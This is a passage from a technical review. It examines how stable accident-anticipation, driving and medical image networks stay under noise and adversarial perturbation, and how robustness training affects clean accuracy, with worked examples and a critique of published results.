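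SECURE has the higher AP in every row. On DAD, the stronger input noise lowers CRASH's AP by 3.8 points and SECURE's by only 0.4. On CCD, the same noise shortens CRASH's average warning by 0.59 seconds and SECURE's by 0.10, perhaps the most useful result for a driver.

The heavier weight noise badly damages both networks. A random ranking of the clips has an AP roughly equal to the share of accident clips, which is 35% in DAD. CRASH's AP of 44.73% is therefore less than ten points above random, compared with 32 points on clean data. SECURE keeps about two thirds of its clean-data advantage over random.

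### What average precision misses

With the lighter level of weight noise on CCD, SECURE's AP is still 99.29%, but its average warning time drops from 4.58 to 3.19 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 19 metres in the 1.39 seconds lost. CRASH loses slightly more, 1.48 seconds, so SECURE's training offered hardly any protection against this loss.

AP can miss this loss because it depends only on how the network ranks the clips. Suppose noise halves every probability. The ranking stays the same, so AP does not change. But a probability that used to climb from 0.6 to 0.9 now climbs from 0.3 to 0.45 and never reaches an alarm threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would restore the warning, but only if someone noticed the problem. The published averages do not show whether the probabilities fell in this way or the curves changed shape.

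A longer warning is not always better, either. On DAD, the heaviest weight noise lengthened both networks' warnings while their AP fell sharply. In *Predict and Resist*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2025) trained a version of their accident network without its main loss term, and on CCD it had an AP of 33.3% and a mean warning of 5.00 seconds. The AP equals the share of accident clips in the data set, and the mean warning equals the length of a clip. A network that raised an alarm in the first frame of every clip would have the same scores and would also be perfectly stable.

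### Does SECURE meet its own definition?

The definition limits four distances, but Wang and colleagues do not set values for the limits or report any of the distances, so the results don't show how far the outputs or features moved under noise. AP under noise is an indirect substitute. It can change little even when single clips shift a lot, and it can fall because tiny shifts reorder clips with nearly equal scores.

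Weight noise fits the definition even less well, because it changes the network, whereas the definition requires a fixed network and a changed input. A dirty lens does not alter a network's parameters, although faulty memory or rounding to fewer bits could. Each draw of weight noise also produces a different network, so the result of one draw is a poor guide to the next. The paper gives a single figure per setting and does not report how much it varies across repeated draws or training runs.

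The tests also leave out attacks, although SECURE trains on perturbations found with PGD. A more informative test would use a stronger PGD attack than the one in training, targeting the alarm or the hidden state.

The results support only the claim that random noise in the features and in one layer's weights reduced SECURE's accuracy less than CRASH's on two data sets.

### Where does the improvement come from?

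On clean DAD clips, SECURE's AP is 1.5 points higher than CRASH's. Wang and colleagues suggest that real driving recordings already contain noise and that their training reduces its influence. This is possible, but a gain of this size could also come from choosing a different version of the network during training. *ROAR* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) lists the DAD results of several older networks twice, once for a version that balances AP against warning time and once for the version with the best AP. One of them, UString, has an AP of 53.7% in the first list and 68.4% in the second, a difference about ten times SECURE's gain. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the version they tested.

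Additional training is another possible explanation. The ablation should have ruled this out. It adds the loss terms one at a time and reports AP on DAD under the stronger input noise.

| Loss | AP | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 63.37% | |
| Prediction consistency added | 63.47% | +0.10 |
| Prediction stability added | 64.80% | +1.33 |
| Latent consistency added | 65.29% | +0.49 |
| Latent stability added | 68.32% | +3.03 |

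The first row has the same reported AP and warning time as the unmodified CRASH, so it appears to be CRASH itself and not a copy trained further on the task loss alone. The second row is a partial control, since that network presumably did train further and gained only 0.10 points. But the consistency penalty kept it close to CRASH, so we don't know how much it would have gained without the penalty. The ablation also doesn't include results on clean clips, so we can't use it to explain the gain on them.

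Latent stability contributes more than the other three terms together, despite its weight of only 0.01. This may be because it changes which perturbations the search finds, since the printed formula, as the previous section described, adds the penalties without their weights. The prediction stability penalty, with its weight of 50, then applies to these new perturbations. In that case the gain would come from training on different perturbations and not from the latent penalty. Removing each term in turn from the full loss, while keeping the search the same, would show whether this explanation is right.

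Wang and colleagues also describe their clean results as state of the art, but ROAR had already reached 76.0% on DAD in November 2025, and the network in *Predict and Resist* had reached 91.2%. However, the latter network's mean warning was 4.59 seconds. DAD's crashes begin about half a second before the end of a five-second clip, so a warning can be at most about 4.5 seconds unless it is counted to the end of the clip. Either way, the alarm must sound almost from the first frame. By Zhao and colleagues' stricter count, even a perfect network would average a warning of less than two seconds on their data. A network that identifies accident clips so early may be relying on something other than danger, such as the type of camera or the location.

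### Noise tests on other accident networks

*Predict and Resist* and ROAR show whether the pattern in SECURE's results recurs. They are not independent checks, because both share authors with CRASH and test their authors' own networks.

*Predict and Resist* also found a loss of warning time. On CCD, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 shortened the warning from 4.29 to 3.43 seconds, although AP fell only from 99.8% to 98.0%. Corrupting half of the input values had almost the same effect. The noise levels cannot be compared with SECURE's because the papers use different scales.

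Liu and colleagues designed this network to remove noise from its features with two diffusion modules, and also tested it without them. Across the clean test and five noise levels, the modules raised AP in five of six cases, but never by more than 0.6 points, and shortened the warning in five of six. These results may be partly due to the design, which adds the denoised features, multiplied by 0.15, to the original ones, so much of the original noise can remain.

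ROAR's noise test used a third data set, A3D, in which 1,087 of 1,201 clips contain an accident, so guessing would score an AP of about 90.5%. Under the strongest noise, the network's AP fell from 95.3% to 92.3%. Liu and colleagues describe this as resilient, though the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Even the weakest noise shortened the warning time from 3.73 to 3.27 seconds. Liu and colleagues also describe the noise as a way to help the network learn more resilient features, so the network may have trained on the same kind of noise.

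Real cameras fail in less random ways. *Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation* (2025) describes tests in which ten frames (half a second) periodically went missing, and others in which a large part of the picture was covered. Both faults made the network more likely to predict an accident. The paper attributes this to the fact that dashcam pictures also disappear in some real crashes. When the covering came and went at regular intervals, the predicted accident probability rose and fell with it. Gaussian noise on features would probably not reveal this weakness, because the network reacts to a specific pattern it has learned to associate with crashes.

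### DRIVE and the steering error that fell under noise

Lai and colleagues tested DRIVE on recordings of motorway commutes in California. Unlike SECURE's tests, theirs included pixel noise. Without noise, DRIVE's average steering error was 2.317, compared with 2.336 for the concept-based network it started from. With pixel noise of standard deviation 0.08, the original network's error rose to 2.574, while DRIVE's fell to 0.667.

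Noise adds no information about the road, so an error 71% lower than on clean images needs an explanation. DRIVE's training on perturbations of a similar size might have made it better suited to noisy images, but differences between the test clips or a mistake in the table seem at least as likely. The original network had no such training, and it also improved on its clean result under slightly stronger noise, from 2.336 to 1.752.

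If accurate, the figure would count against DRIVE's stability. If both errors come from the same clips, the average error can fall by 1.65 only if the predictions change by at least 1.65 on average. The original network's errors at the same noise level require an average change of only 0.24, although the actual change could have been larger.

The overlap between the top concepts before and after adding noise was 0.49 for DRIVE and 0.34 for the original network. DRIVE's explanations are more stable, but more than half of its top concepts still change.

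DRIVE's ablation has the same flaw as SECURE's, since its first row repeats the original network's results, but it is more informative in one respect because it tests the two concept terms separately from the two output terms. The concept terms alone raised the overlap to 0.47, and the output terms alone to 0.40. This supports having separate conditions for the internal representation. The output terms reduced the steering error more than the concept terms did, but the doubts about the steering figures apply to this result too.

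### Stable concepts in medical images

Hu and colleagues tested their Stable Vision Concept Transformer on images of skin lesions, lungs, blood cells and retinas. The table compares it with an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 10/255. Concept change is how far the attack moved the concept vector, divided by the vector's original length.

| Data set | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Concept change |
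|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin) | Bottleneck | 93.61% | 88.70% | 0.40 |
| | Stable | 99.05% | 97.24% | 0.17 |
| Covid19-CT (lungs) | Bottleneck | 79.75% | 65.12% | 0.72 |
| | Stable | 81.37% | 71.65% | 0.71 |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | Bottleneck | 94.97% | 75.63% | 0.69 |
| | Stable | 96.96% | 92.65% | 0.51 |
| OCT2017 (retinas) | Bottleneck | 97.50% | 90.58% | 0.41 |
| | Stable | 99.50% | 98.48% | 0.36 |

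The stable model is more accurate throughout. Some of this advantage comes from image features that the bottleneck does not use, rather than from stability. A version with those features but without the added noise and denoising scored 95.28% on attacked skin images. The noise and denoising added two to five points, depending on the data set.

The concepts were less stable than the accuracy. On the retinal scans, the attack moved the concept vector by more than a third of its length but reduced accuracy by only one point. On the lung scans, the stable model's concepts moved almost as far as the bottleneck's. The smallest change, 0.17 on skin lesions, depended on the list of concepts. When Hu and colleagues repeated the test with two other lists, the changes were 0.33 and 0.26.

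For a patient, the type of error matters more than the total number of errors. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that a model identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. On the lung scans, the attack reduced the stable model's sensitivity from 0.819 to 0.714 and raised its specificity from 0.804 to 0.930. The model would miss 29 out of 100 infected patients instead of 18, while false alarms among 100 healthy people would fall from 20 to 7. The ordinary bottleneck shifted in the same direction, with missed cases rising from 20 to 42. Under attack, both models became more likely to call a scan healthy, and missing an infected patient is the more dangerous mistake when screening for an infectious disease.

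The exact sizes are doubtful because the sensitivity and specificity figures do not fit the accuracy table. With two classes, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of ill and healthy people in the test set. For the stable model, the clean figures imply that about 65% of the scans show the disease, while the attacked figures imply 99%. The bottleneck's clean accuracy of 79.75% is lower than both its sensitivity and its specificity, which is impossible on a single test set. The figures may come from different runs.

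BloodMNIST has a similar discrepancy. The version without noise and denoising scores 87.71% under attack in the main comparison and 80.59% in the ablation, although both figures should describe the same network. That gap is larger than the main comparison's improvement from adding noise and denoising.

Hu and colleagues balanced the classes in HAM10000 by adding images resampled from the rarer classes. They do not report whether they did this before or after separating the training and test images. If they did it before, copies of the same picture could be in both sets and inflate the accuracy, so the skin results need a further check.

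### How strong was the medical attack?

The main text describes a ten-step PGD attack, but Hu and colleagues write in the limitations section that they tested only Gaussian noise. The results look more like those of random noise or a weak attack. The ordinary bottleneck had no protection, yet it kept 88.70% accuracy on skin lesions at 10/255. In the experiments described earlier, attacks of 2/255 reduced the original CLIP's average accuracy to zero.

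The paper's theorem does not fill this gap, because the noise in the experiments had a standard deviation of only 8/255. At this noise level, randomized smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies can certify a Euclidean radius of at most about 0.085. Changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 10/255 gives a Euclidean norm of about 15, roughly 180 times that radius. The medical results therefore provide evidence about mild disturbances but little about the worst case.

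### An independent replication

The medical network uses the same noise-and-denoise method as Hu and colleagues' earlier paper on faithful vision transformers, and an outside group has tested that method. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the paper's ImageNet experiments and also corrected the theorem discussed earlier. They first used a PGD attack to change each colour value by up to 8/255. They then turned each explanation into a map of the pixels that mattered for the prediction, split the map into foreground and background, and compared it with an outline of the object.

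For the main explanation method, Transformer Attribution, denoising raised the share of correctly labelled pixels from 73% to 77%. The original paper reported a rise from 73% to 76%, so the central result was replicated. Other methods scored lower than in the original paper. For example, the overlap between GradCAM's map and the true outline was 0.42 instead of 0.58.

Kurek and colleagues then added denoising to six explanation methods on two networks and found that it did not help in every case. On the standard vision transformer, it helped five methods and made almost no difference to the sixth. On DeiT, a related network, it raised the pixel score for Transformer Attribution from 68% to 79% but lowered the score for raw attention weights from 66% to 60%.

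The replication also found a strange pattern in all but two of the 144 figures in the original results table, which covers three networks, six methods and eight measures. DeiT's figures are exactly 0.01 higher than the standard transformer's, and Swin's are exactly 0.02 higher. Transformer Attribution scores 0.03 lower without denoising than with it. Each of the four remaining methods scores 0.02 lower than the one before it, or 0.01 lower on classification accuracy.

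Separate measurements on different networks and data sets would rarely be this regular. Kurek and colleagues could not explain the discrepancies. The original authors told them that the public code was out of date, but did not supply the newer version or answer a later request. The pattern does not show how the figures were produced, but until someone can rerun the original code, the replication's measurements are the better evidence.

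### Running time

Denoising made the replication's experiments about ten times slower. With Transformer Attribution, the time for 4,276 images rose from 56 minutes to just over ten hours (from 0.8 to 8.5 seconds per image) on half of an A100 data-centre graphics card. Kurek and colleagues dispute Hu and colleagues' claim that the method is efficient. The medical paper lists the same 17.56 billion operations with and without denoising, so its count evidently leaves out the diffusion model.

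These times are for only two noisy copies of each image, with 45 denoising steps per copy. At the same speed, the 1,000 copies for a typical certificate would take more than an hour per image. Carlini and colleagues' single-step denoising might reduce this to about a minute and a half. A dashcam that records 20 frames per second allows 0.05 seconds per frame. Better software would help, because the replication's code processed one image at a time and left much of the graphics card idle. But even with only two copies per frame, the code would have to run about 170 times faster to keep up.

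## What do consistency and stability cost in clean accuracy?

Training an image classifier for stability usually lowers its clean accuracy, often by several percentage points. SECURE looks like an exception, because its average precision on clean dashcam clips was slightly higher than CRASH's. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. One theorem shows that it is unavoidable under certain assumptions about the data, and another shows that it can be avoided under different assumptions.

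### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has one reliable feature, which is either +1 or −1 and matches the true class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η in one class and −η in the other.

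Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51% of the time. Averaging all of them cancels most of the noise, so the average has an expected value three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time. A network trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

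An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that uses only this average then drops to 0.1% accuracy. The same attack moves the reliable feature only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

We can derive the limit for other classifiers by counting. Out of 1,000 inputs, the reliable feature is right for 950 and wrong for 50. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features on at least 40 of the 50 inputs where the reliable feature is wrong. After the attack, the other 950 inputs look like those 50, with the reliable feature pointing to one class and the weak features to the other. The classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 190 of the 950 right.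 If all 10 of its original mistakes were on the 50 inputs, it now gets all 50 wrong, because all their features point to the wrong class. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

If the reliable feature matches the label with probability p and a classifier has clean error δ, its robust accuracy is at most δ × p/(1 − p). For example, when p is 95%, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy.

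The result depends on the assumptions that the reliable feature is imperfect, that no other robust feature makes up for its mistakes, and that the attacker can move all the weak features at once, each by at least 2η. More training data would not help, because the theorem covers every possible classifier. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a related result for a different model with Gaussian classes. In that model, too, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

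*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. A calculation from our example supports this objection. The attacked weak features typically favour the wrong class by about 66 million to one, while the reliable feature favours the right class by only 19 to one. Someone who knew how the data arise, but not that an attack had taken place, would therefore choose the wrong class. Robustness lowers clean accuracy here because the radius is large enough for the attack to reverse real evidence.

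Photographs may well contain such evidence. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises work by Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute the conflict to features that help with clean images but are sensitive to small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks because people ignore such features. If a network recognises accident clips partly by traces of the camera or video compression, losing those traces lowers its benchmark score but may make little difference on the road.

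### How TRADES divides the error

TRADES is the best-known method for controlling the trade-off. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it from a simple way of counting mistakes. A network can fail within the radius for two reasons. It may already misclassify the clean input, or it may classify the clean input correctly although a permitted perturbation changes the answer. The share of inputs with the first problem is the natural error, and the share with the second is the boundary error:

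robust error = natural error + boundary error

If clean accuracy is 85% and robust accuracy is 50%, the natural error is 15%, the boundary error is 35% and the robust error is 50%.

Gradient descent cannot reduce these shares directly, because a slight change in a parameter usually changes no decision at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace both errors with smooth losses that limit them from above. For a network with several classes, the total loss is

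L(f(x), y) + β × max L(f(x), f(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the true label and L is a loss such as cross-entropy. The first term compares the clean output with the label. The second compares the clean and perturbed outputs, so it penalises a lack of prediction stability. TRADES has no reference model and no latent term. The weight β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy. *SORA* (2026) uses TRADES as a comparison method with a weight of 6 and Kullback–Leibler divergence in the second term.

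Suppose a network gives the correct label of an accident frame a probability of 0.60, which falls to 0.41 under the worst perturbation. Its loss on the label is 0.51 and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.07, so its total loss is 0.58 if the divergence has a weight of 1 and 0.95 if it has a weight of 6. A network that answers 0.5 for every frame is useless, but its predictions never change, so its total loss is 0.69 at either weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 6 therefore gives the useless network the lower loss on this frame.

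Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with points on a line whose true class alternates in stripes as wide as the perturbation radius. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because a perturbation can move any point into a neighboring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a lower robust error, 50%, because it is wrong on half the points and perturbations never change its answer. However, as in Tsipras and colleagues' example, the perturbations reach points whose true class is different.

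The paper also proves that no tighter limit on the robust error holds for every data distribution. The limit can still be loose for a particular distribution, such as that of photographs.

The published test of the weight is now mainly of historical interest. It used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per colour value (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

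| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

As the weight rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. The gain is about four points for each point lost when the weight goes from 0.1 to 1, but only about one when it goes from 1 to 5. In the same test on MNIST digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point in total, so the loss also depends on how hard the task is.

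The attack was weak by current standards. *Robust Alignment*, which proposed letting features move with the input, also retrained TRADES on ResNet-18 and reported a clean accuracy of 79.7%. Robust accuracy was 52.1% under ten-step PGD but only 47.6% under AutoAttack.

### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that common image data sets do not resemble these examples. They first excluded a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images from two of the data sets. They then measured the distance, in the maximum norm, from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The table shows the smallest distance in each data set.

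| Data set | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The regions around two images must not overlap, so the radius should be compared with half the distance between them. Half the distance exceeds the usual radius in all four data sets, though on SVHN it is only 1.5 times the radius. Yang and colleagues summarize the separation as three to seven times the radius, but they are referring to the full distance. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the same factor for half the distance, which is about twice too high.

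When classes are separated in this way, a robust and accurate classifier exists. It computes the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. If the classes are at least 0.212 apart and a perturbation moves an image by 0.031, the image is still at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other, so the classifier labels it correctly. The distances, which serve as the class scores, also change smoothly, because none of them can change by more than the image moves.

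However, the rule needs every possible member of each class, and a data set contains only a sample. With only the training images, the rule becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a new photograph of a cat may well be closer in pixel values to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat.

Measuring class separation in a sample also cannot rule out the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues describe. Suppose we draw 10,000 inputs from their data model, with the 10,000 weak features used above. With so many noisy features, any two inputs differ widely in at least one. Even the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, and half of that is over 30 times the attack radius of 0.06. This sample would easily pass Yang and colleagues' test, yet no classifier could be both accurate and robust on new inputs from the same data model. Yang and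 colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish separation for the whole distribution.

The distance between recorded images also doesn't show which label is right for the images in between. On MNIST, half that distance is 0.369, but when Tramèr and colleagues' program altered digits by at most 0.3, people gave about a fifth of them a different label.

The theorem shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on separated data, and the measurements make this plausible for clean benchmark images at small radii. Nobody has shown the same for dashcam clips, and a clip of a near miss can look almost identical to a clip of a crash until the last moment.

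### Why training fails to find such a classifier

Limited training data is one reason robust training lowers clean accuracy. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at a weight of 6, it classified 91% of the training images correctly under attack, but only 49% of the test images. Clean accuracy was 99% in training and 84% on the test set. The network could fit the training set robustly, but that fit generalized poorly to new images.

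Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, often helps with this problem. On SVHN, with TRADES at a weight of 3, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both rose, clean accuracy and robustness were not in direct conflict at that setting.

The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the size of the network. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues raised the TRADES weight from 1 to 6 for two networks. The smaller network's clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.5%, while the larger one's stayed at 99.6%. The smaller network also reached only 97.5% on its training images, so it apparently lacked the capacity to both fit the labels and remain stable.

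Training procedures can also lower clean accuracy with almost no gain in robustness. *Robust Alignment* identified training images so close to the decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual radius could change their predicted class. Using smaller perturbations for these images hardly affected the network's robustness, and with a suitable size it improved clean accuracy. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the complete method, RAAT, raised clean accuracy on ResNet-18 from 82.9% to 83.7% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. These gains are modest, and on a larger network clean accuracy barely changed.

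Extra data has helped far more. The stability term in TRADES does not use the true label, so training can also use unlabelled images. More recent methods generate additional training images with diffusion models. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The first row comes from the study by Hou and Liu described below, the next three from *Robust Alignment*, and the last from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks.

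| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 95.4% | 0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Attacked images | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 85.4% | 51.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | RAAT | 87.5% | 51.8% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Attacked images, with 300 million generated images added | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, is from 2024 and still topped the leaderboard in April 2026. MeanSparse scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.3%, but a stronger attack reduces its score to 73.1%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the generated images, because the network is also much larger, but it does show that much of the loss of clean accuracy in smaller experiments is avoidable.

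More data does not always help. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model with hard examples, in which the difference between the classes is small compared with the radius. Adding hard examples to the training data raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. The network learns a real but weak signal that an attack within the radius can reverse.

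### What robustness costs today

A robust network's clean accuracy is hard to interpret without an ordinary network to compare it with. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected such comparisons for 186 RobustBench networks published between 2018 and 2024. Where figures for an ordinary network of the same architecture were available, the average loss in clean accuracy was as follows.

| Data set and radius | Average loss |
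|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean radius 0.5 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 14.0 points |

These averages include many older networks, so they overstate what the best current methods lose. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network's clean accuracy is 1.7 points below that of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in the table above, and 5.8 points below that of the best ordinary network in Bunzel's data, which reaches 99.5%. A fair comparison would require training the same large network on the same 300 million generated images without attacks, but Bunzel found no published figure for an ordinary network of that size. Robustness is clearly much harder to achieve with 100 classes than with ten. The top CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench, trained with 50 million generated images, has a clean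 accuracy of 75.2% and a robust accuracy of 42.7%.

The loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on the radius. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a separate network for each of several radii and attacked every network at all of those radii. The table shows their results for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The last row is their own method, a single network that receives the expected radius as an additional input.

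| Training radius | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 94.7% | 85.7% | 73.6% | 7.4% |
| 2/255 | 93.2% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 20.0% |
| 4/255 | 90.9% | 85.0% | 79.1% | 31.5% |
| 8/255 | 86.4% | 80.9% | 75.0% | 37.5% |
| All, with the radius as an input | 94.6% | 86.4% | 76.0% | 24.5% |

Training with a perturbation radius of 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points and raises accuracy under attacks of that size by 60 points. If all errors are equally serious, this is worthwhile once slightly more than 1% of inputs carry a worst-case perturbation of that size. Training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by nine points and is worthwhile only if more than 19% of inputs carry a worst-case perturbation of 8/255. Worst-case perturbations are rare in driving, so a designer needs a good reason to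 choose a large radius.

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, Hou and Liu's single network reaches 24.5%, compared with 37.5% for plain adversarial training. This contradicts their claim that it matches or beats the separately trained networks under every attack. The network reaches 46.6% under 20-step PGD, so that attack probably misses many of the harmful perturbations.

The network also has to be set for the expected attack strength. On ResNet-18, the setting for no attack gives 93.9% clean accuracy but only 11.7% under PGD at 8/255. The setting for attacks of 8/255 gives 87.4% clean accuracy and 45.2% under PGD. A dashcam system cannot identify disturbed frames in advance, so it could not switch settings to get the higher accuracy on each frame.

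The separately trained networks are weak too. At 8/255, plain adversarial training reaches 37.5% accuracy under AutoAttack in Hou and Liu's experiments but 51.0% in *Robust Alignment*, with the same architecture and similar clean accuracy. One possible reason is that robust accuracy on test images often falls late in training. *Robust Alignment* uses the version of each network with the best robust accuracy, and Hou and Liu do not mention doing so.

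### Why do some networks gain clean accuracy?

SECURE improved accuracy on clean clips, and clean accuracy also rose in other experiments. Hou and Liu also trained a language model to sort news articles by topic while an attacker replaced words with similar ones. Training against mild replacements raised clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.5%, but training against the strongest ones lowered it to 93.1%. TRADES with a weight of 6 raised the clean accuracy of Yang and colleagues' larger MNIST network from 99.51% to 99.59%, or eight more images classified correctly out of 10,000.

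A small radius can explain why clean accuracy falls little or not at all, since perturbations that barely change the input leave most of the useful features intact. SECURE's radius of 0.01 may be small enough. But a small radius does not explain a gain in accuracy, because at a radius of zero the stability penalty disappears and the network trains only on its other losses.

A gain in clean accuracy can come from regularization, which discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when data were scarce. As they added data, the gain shrank and became a loss. DAD has only 1,750 clips, so a similar effect is plausible there. However, the effect was weaker on photographs than on MNIST digits, and nobody has tested it on DAD.

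Extra training is a third possible explanation for the difference. A finished model that is trained further may improve on its new task loss whether or not that loss includes a stability term. The choice of saved version to test can also add to the difference, as the two published scores for UString showed.

The choice of baseline can also make robust networks appear to gain clean accuracy. Bunzel found only two robust networks that beat the ordinary networks they were matched with, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. The first was compared with a related architecture because no figure was available for the same one. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately used ordinary networks trained with an older recipe, although better versions exist.

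The following comparisons would help to separate these explanations for SECURE.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Small radius | Train with several larger radii | Clean accuracy falls as the radius grows |
| Regularization | Train on a quarter, half and all of the clips, and try dropout instead of the stability penalty | The gain shrinks with more clips, and dropout gives a similar gain |
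| Extra training | Train CRASH further on the task loss alone, for equally long | CRASH gains about as much |
| Choice of version | Choose every version on separate validation clips | The gain shrinks or disappears |

Scores on the training clips would also help identify the cause. If regularization is responsible, the training score should fall or stay the same while the test score rises, whereas both should rise if CRASH had not finished learning.

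Each comparison needs several training runs with different random seeds. If average precision varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two methods with one run each has a standard error of 1.4 points, about the size of SECURE's gain. Five runs per method would reduce this to 0.6 points, making a gain of 1.5 points fairly convincing.

### How an accurate reference limits the loss

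A stability penalty can lower clean accuracy by removing useful features, as in the examples above. Consistency with an accurate reference model helps limit this loss because it pushes the new network's predictions on clean inputs toward ones that are mostly correct.

Consistency with a reference model limits both losses and gains in clean accuracy. If the reference model is right on 95% of clean inputs and the new network gives a different answer on at most 3%, the new network's clean accuracy must be between 92% and 98%. A network that agreed with CRASH on every test clip would have exactly CRASH's score, so SECURE's improvement on clean clips must come from predictions that differ from its reference model's.

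The results for ARREST and FARE, which both keep the new features close to those of a frozen network, are consistent with this. ARREST recovered about a third of the clean accuracy lost in further training on attacked images alone, partly through its noisy replay. FARE kept more clean accuracy on average than a label-based method.

Robust self-training extends the protection to unlabelled data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines it with TRADES. In this version, the network learns from labelled inputs as usual. On unlabelled inputs, its clean outputs must match those of an accurate standard network, and its perturbed outputs must stay close to the same fixed targets. For accident anticipation, this would allow training on unlabelled dashcam footage.

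The additional inputs appear to be essential. Yang and colleagues tested a version of robust self-training that used only the labelled images of CIFAR-10. With a low weight on robustness, its clean accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 83.5% for adversarial training, but its accuracy under PGD was 39.6% instead of 43.5%, so it did not improve the trade-off between the two.

To separate the effects of consistency and stability on clean accuracy in SECURE, we would train four copies of CRASH for the same length of time: one on the task loss alone, one with the consistency penalties added, one with the stability penalties added, and one with both. Suppose their average precision on clean clips were 68.0%, 67.5%, 65.0% and 67.0%, respectively. Adding the stability penalties would then lower average precision by 3 points without the consistency penalties, but by only 0.5 points with them. SECURE's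 published ablation can't provide these figures because it includes only results under noise.

The protection depends on how accurate the reference is. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but CRASH probably makes many more mistakes on DAD, and a new network would repeat them.

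## How could the criteria become safety requirements?

Wang and colleagues don't set values for SECURE's four limits. Official texts similarly call for manufacturers to show that a network is stable but don't specify how stable it has to be. An engineer therefore has to work out those values from the harm that a late or false alarm could cause.

### What official texts ask for

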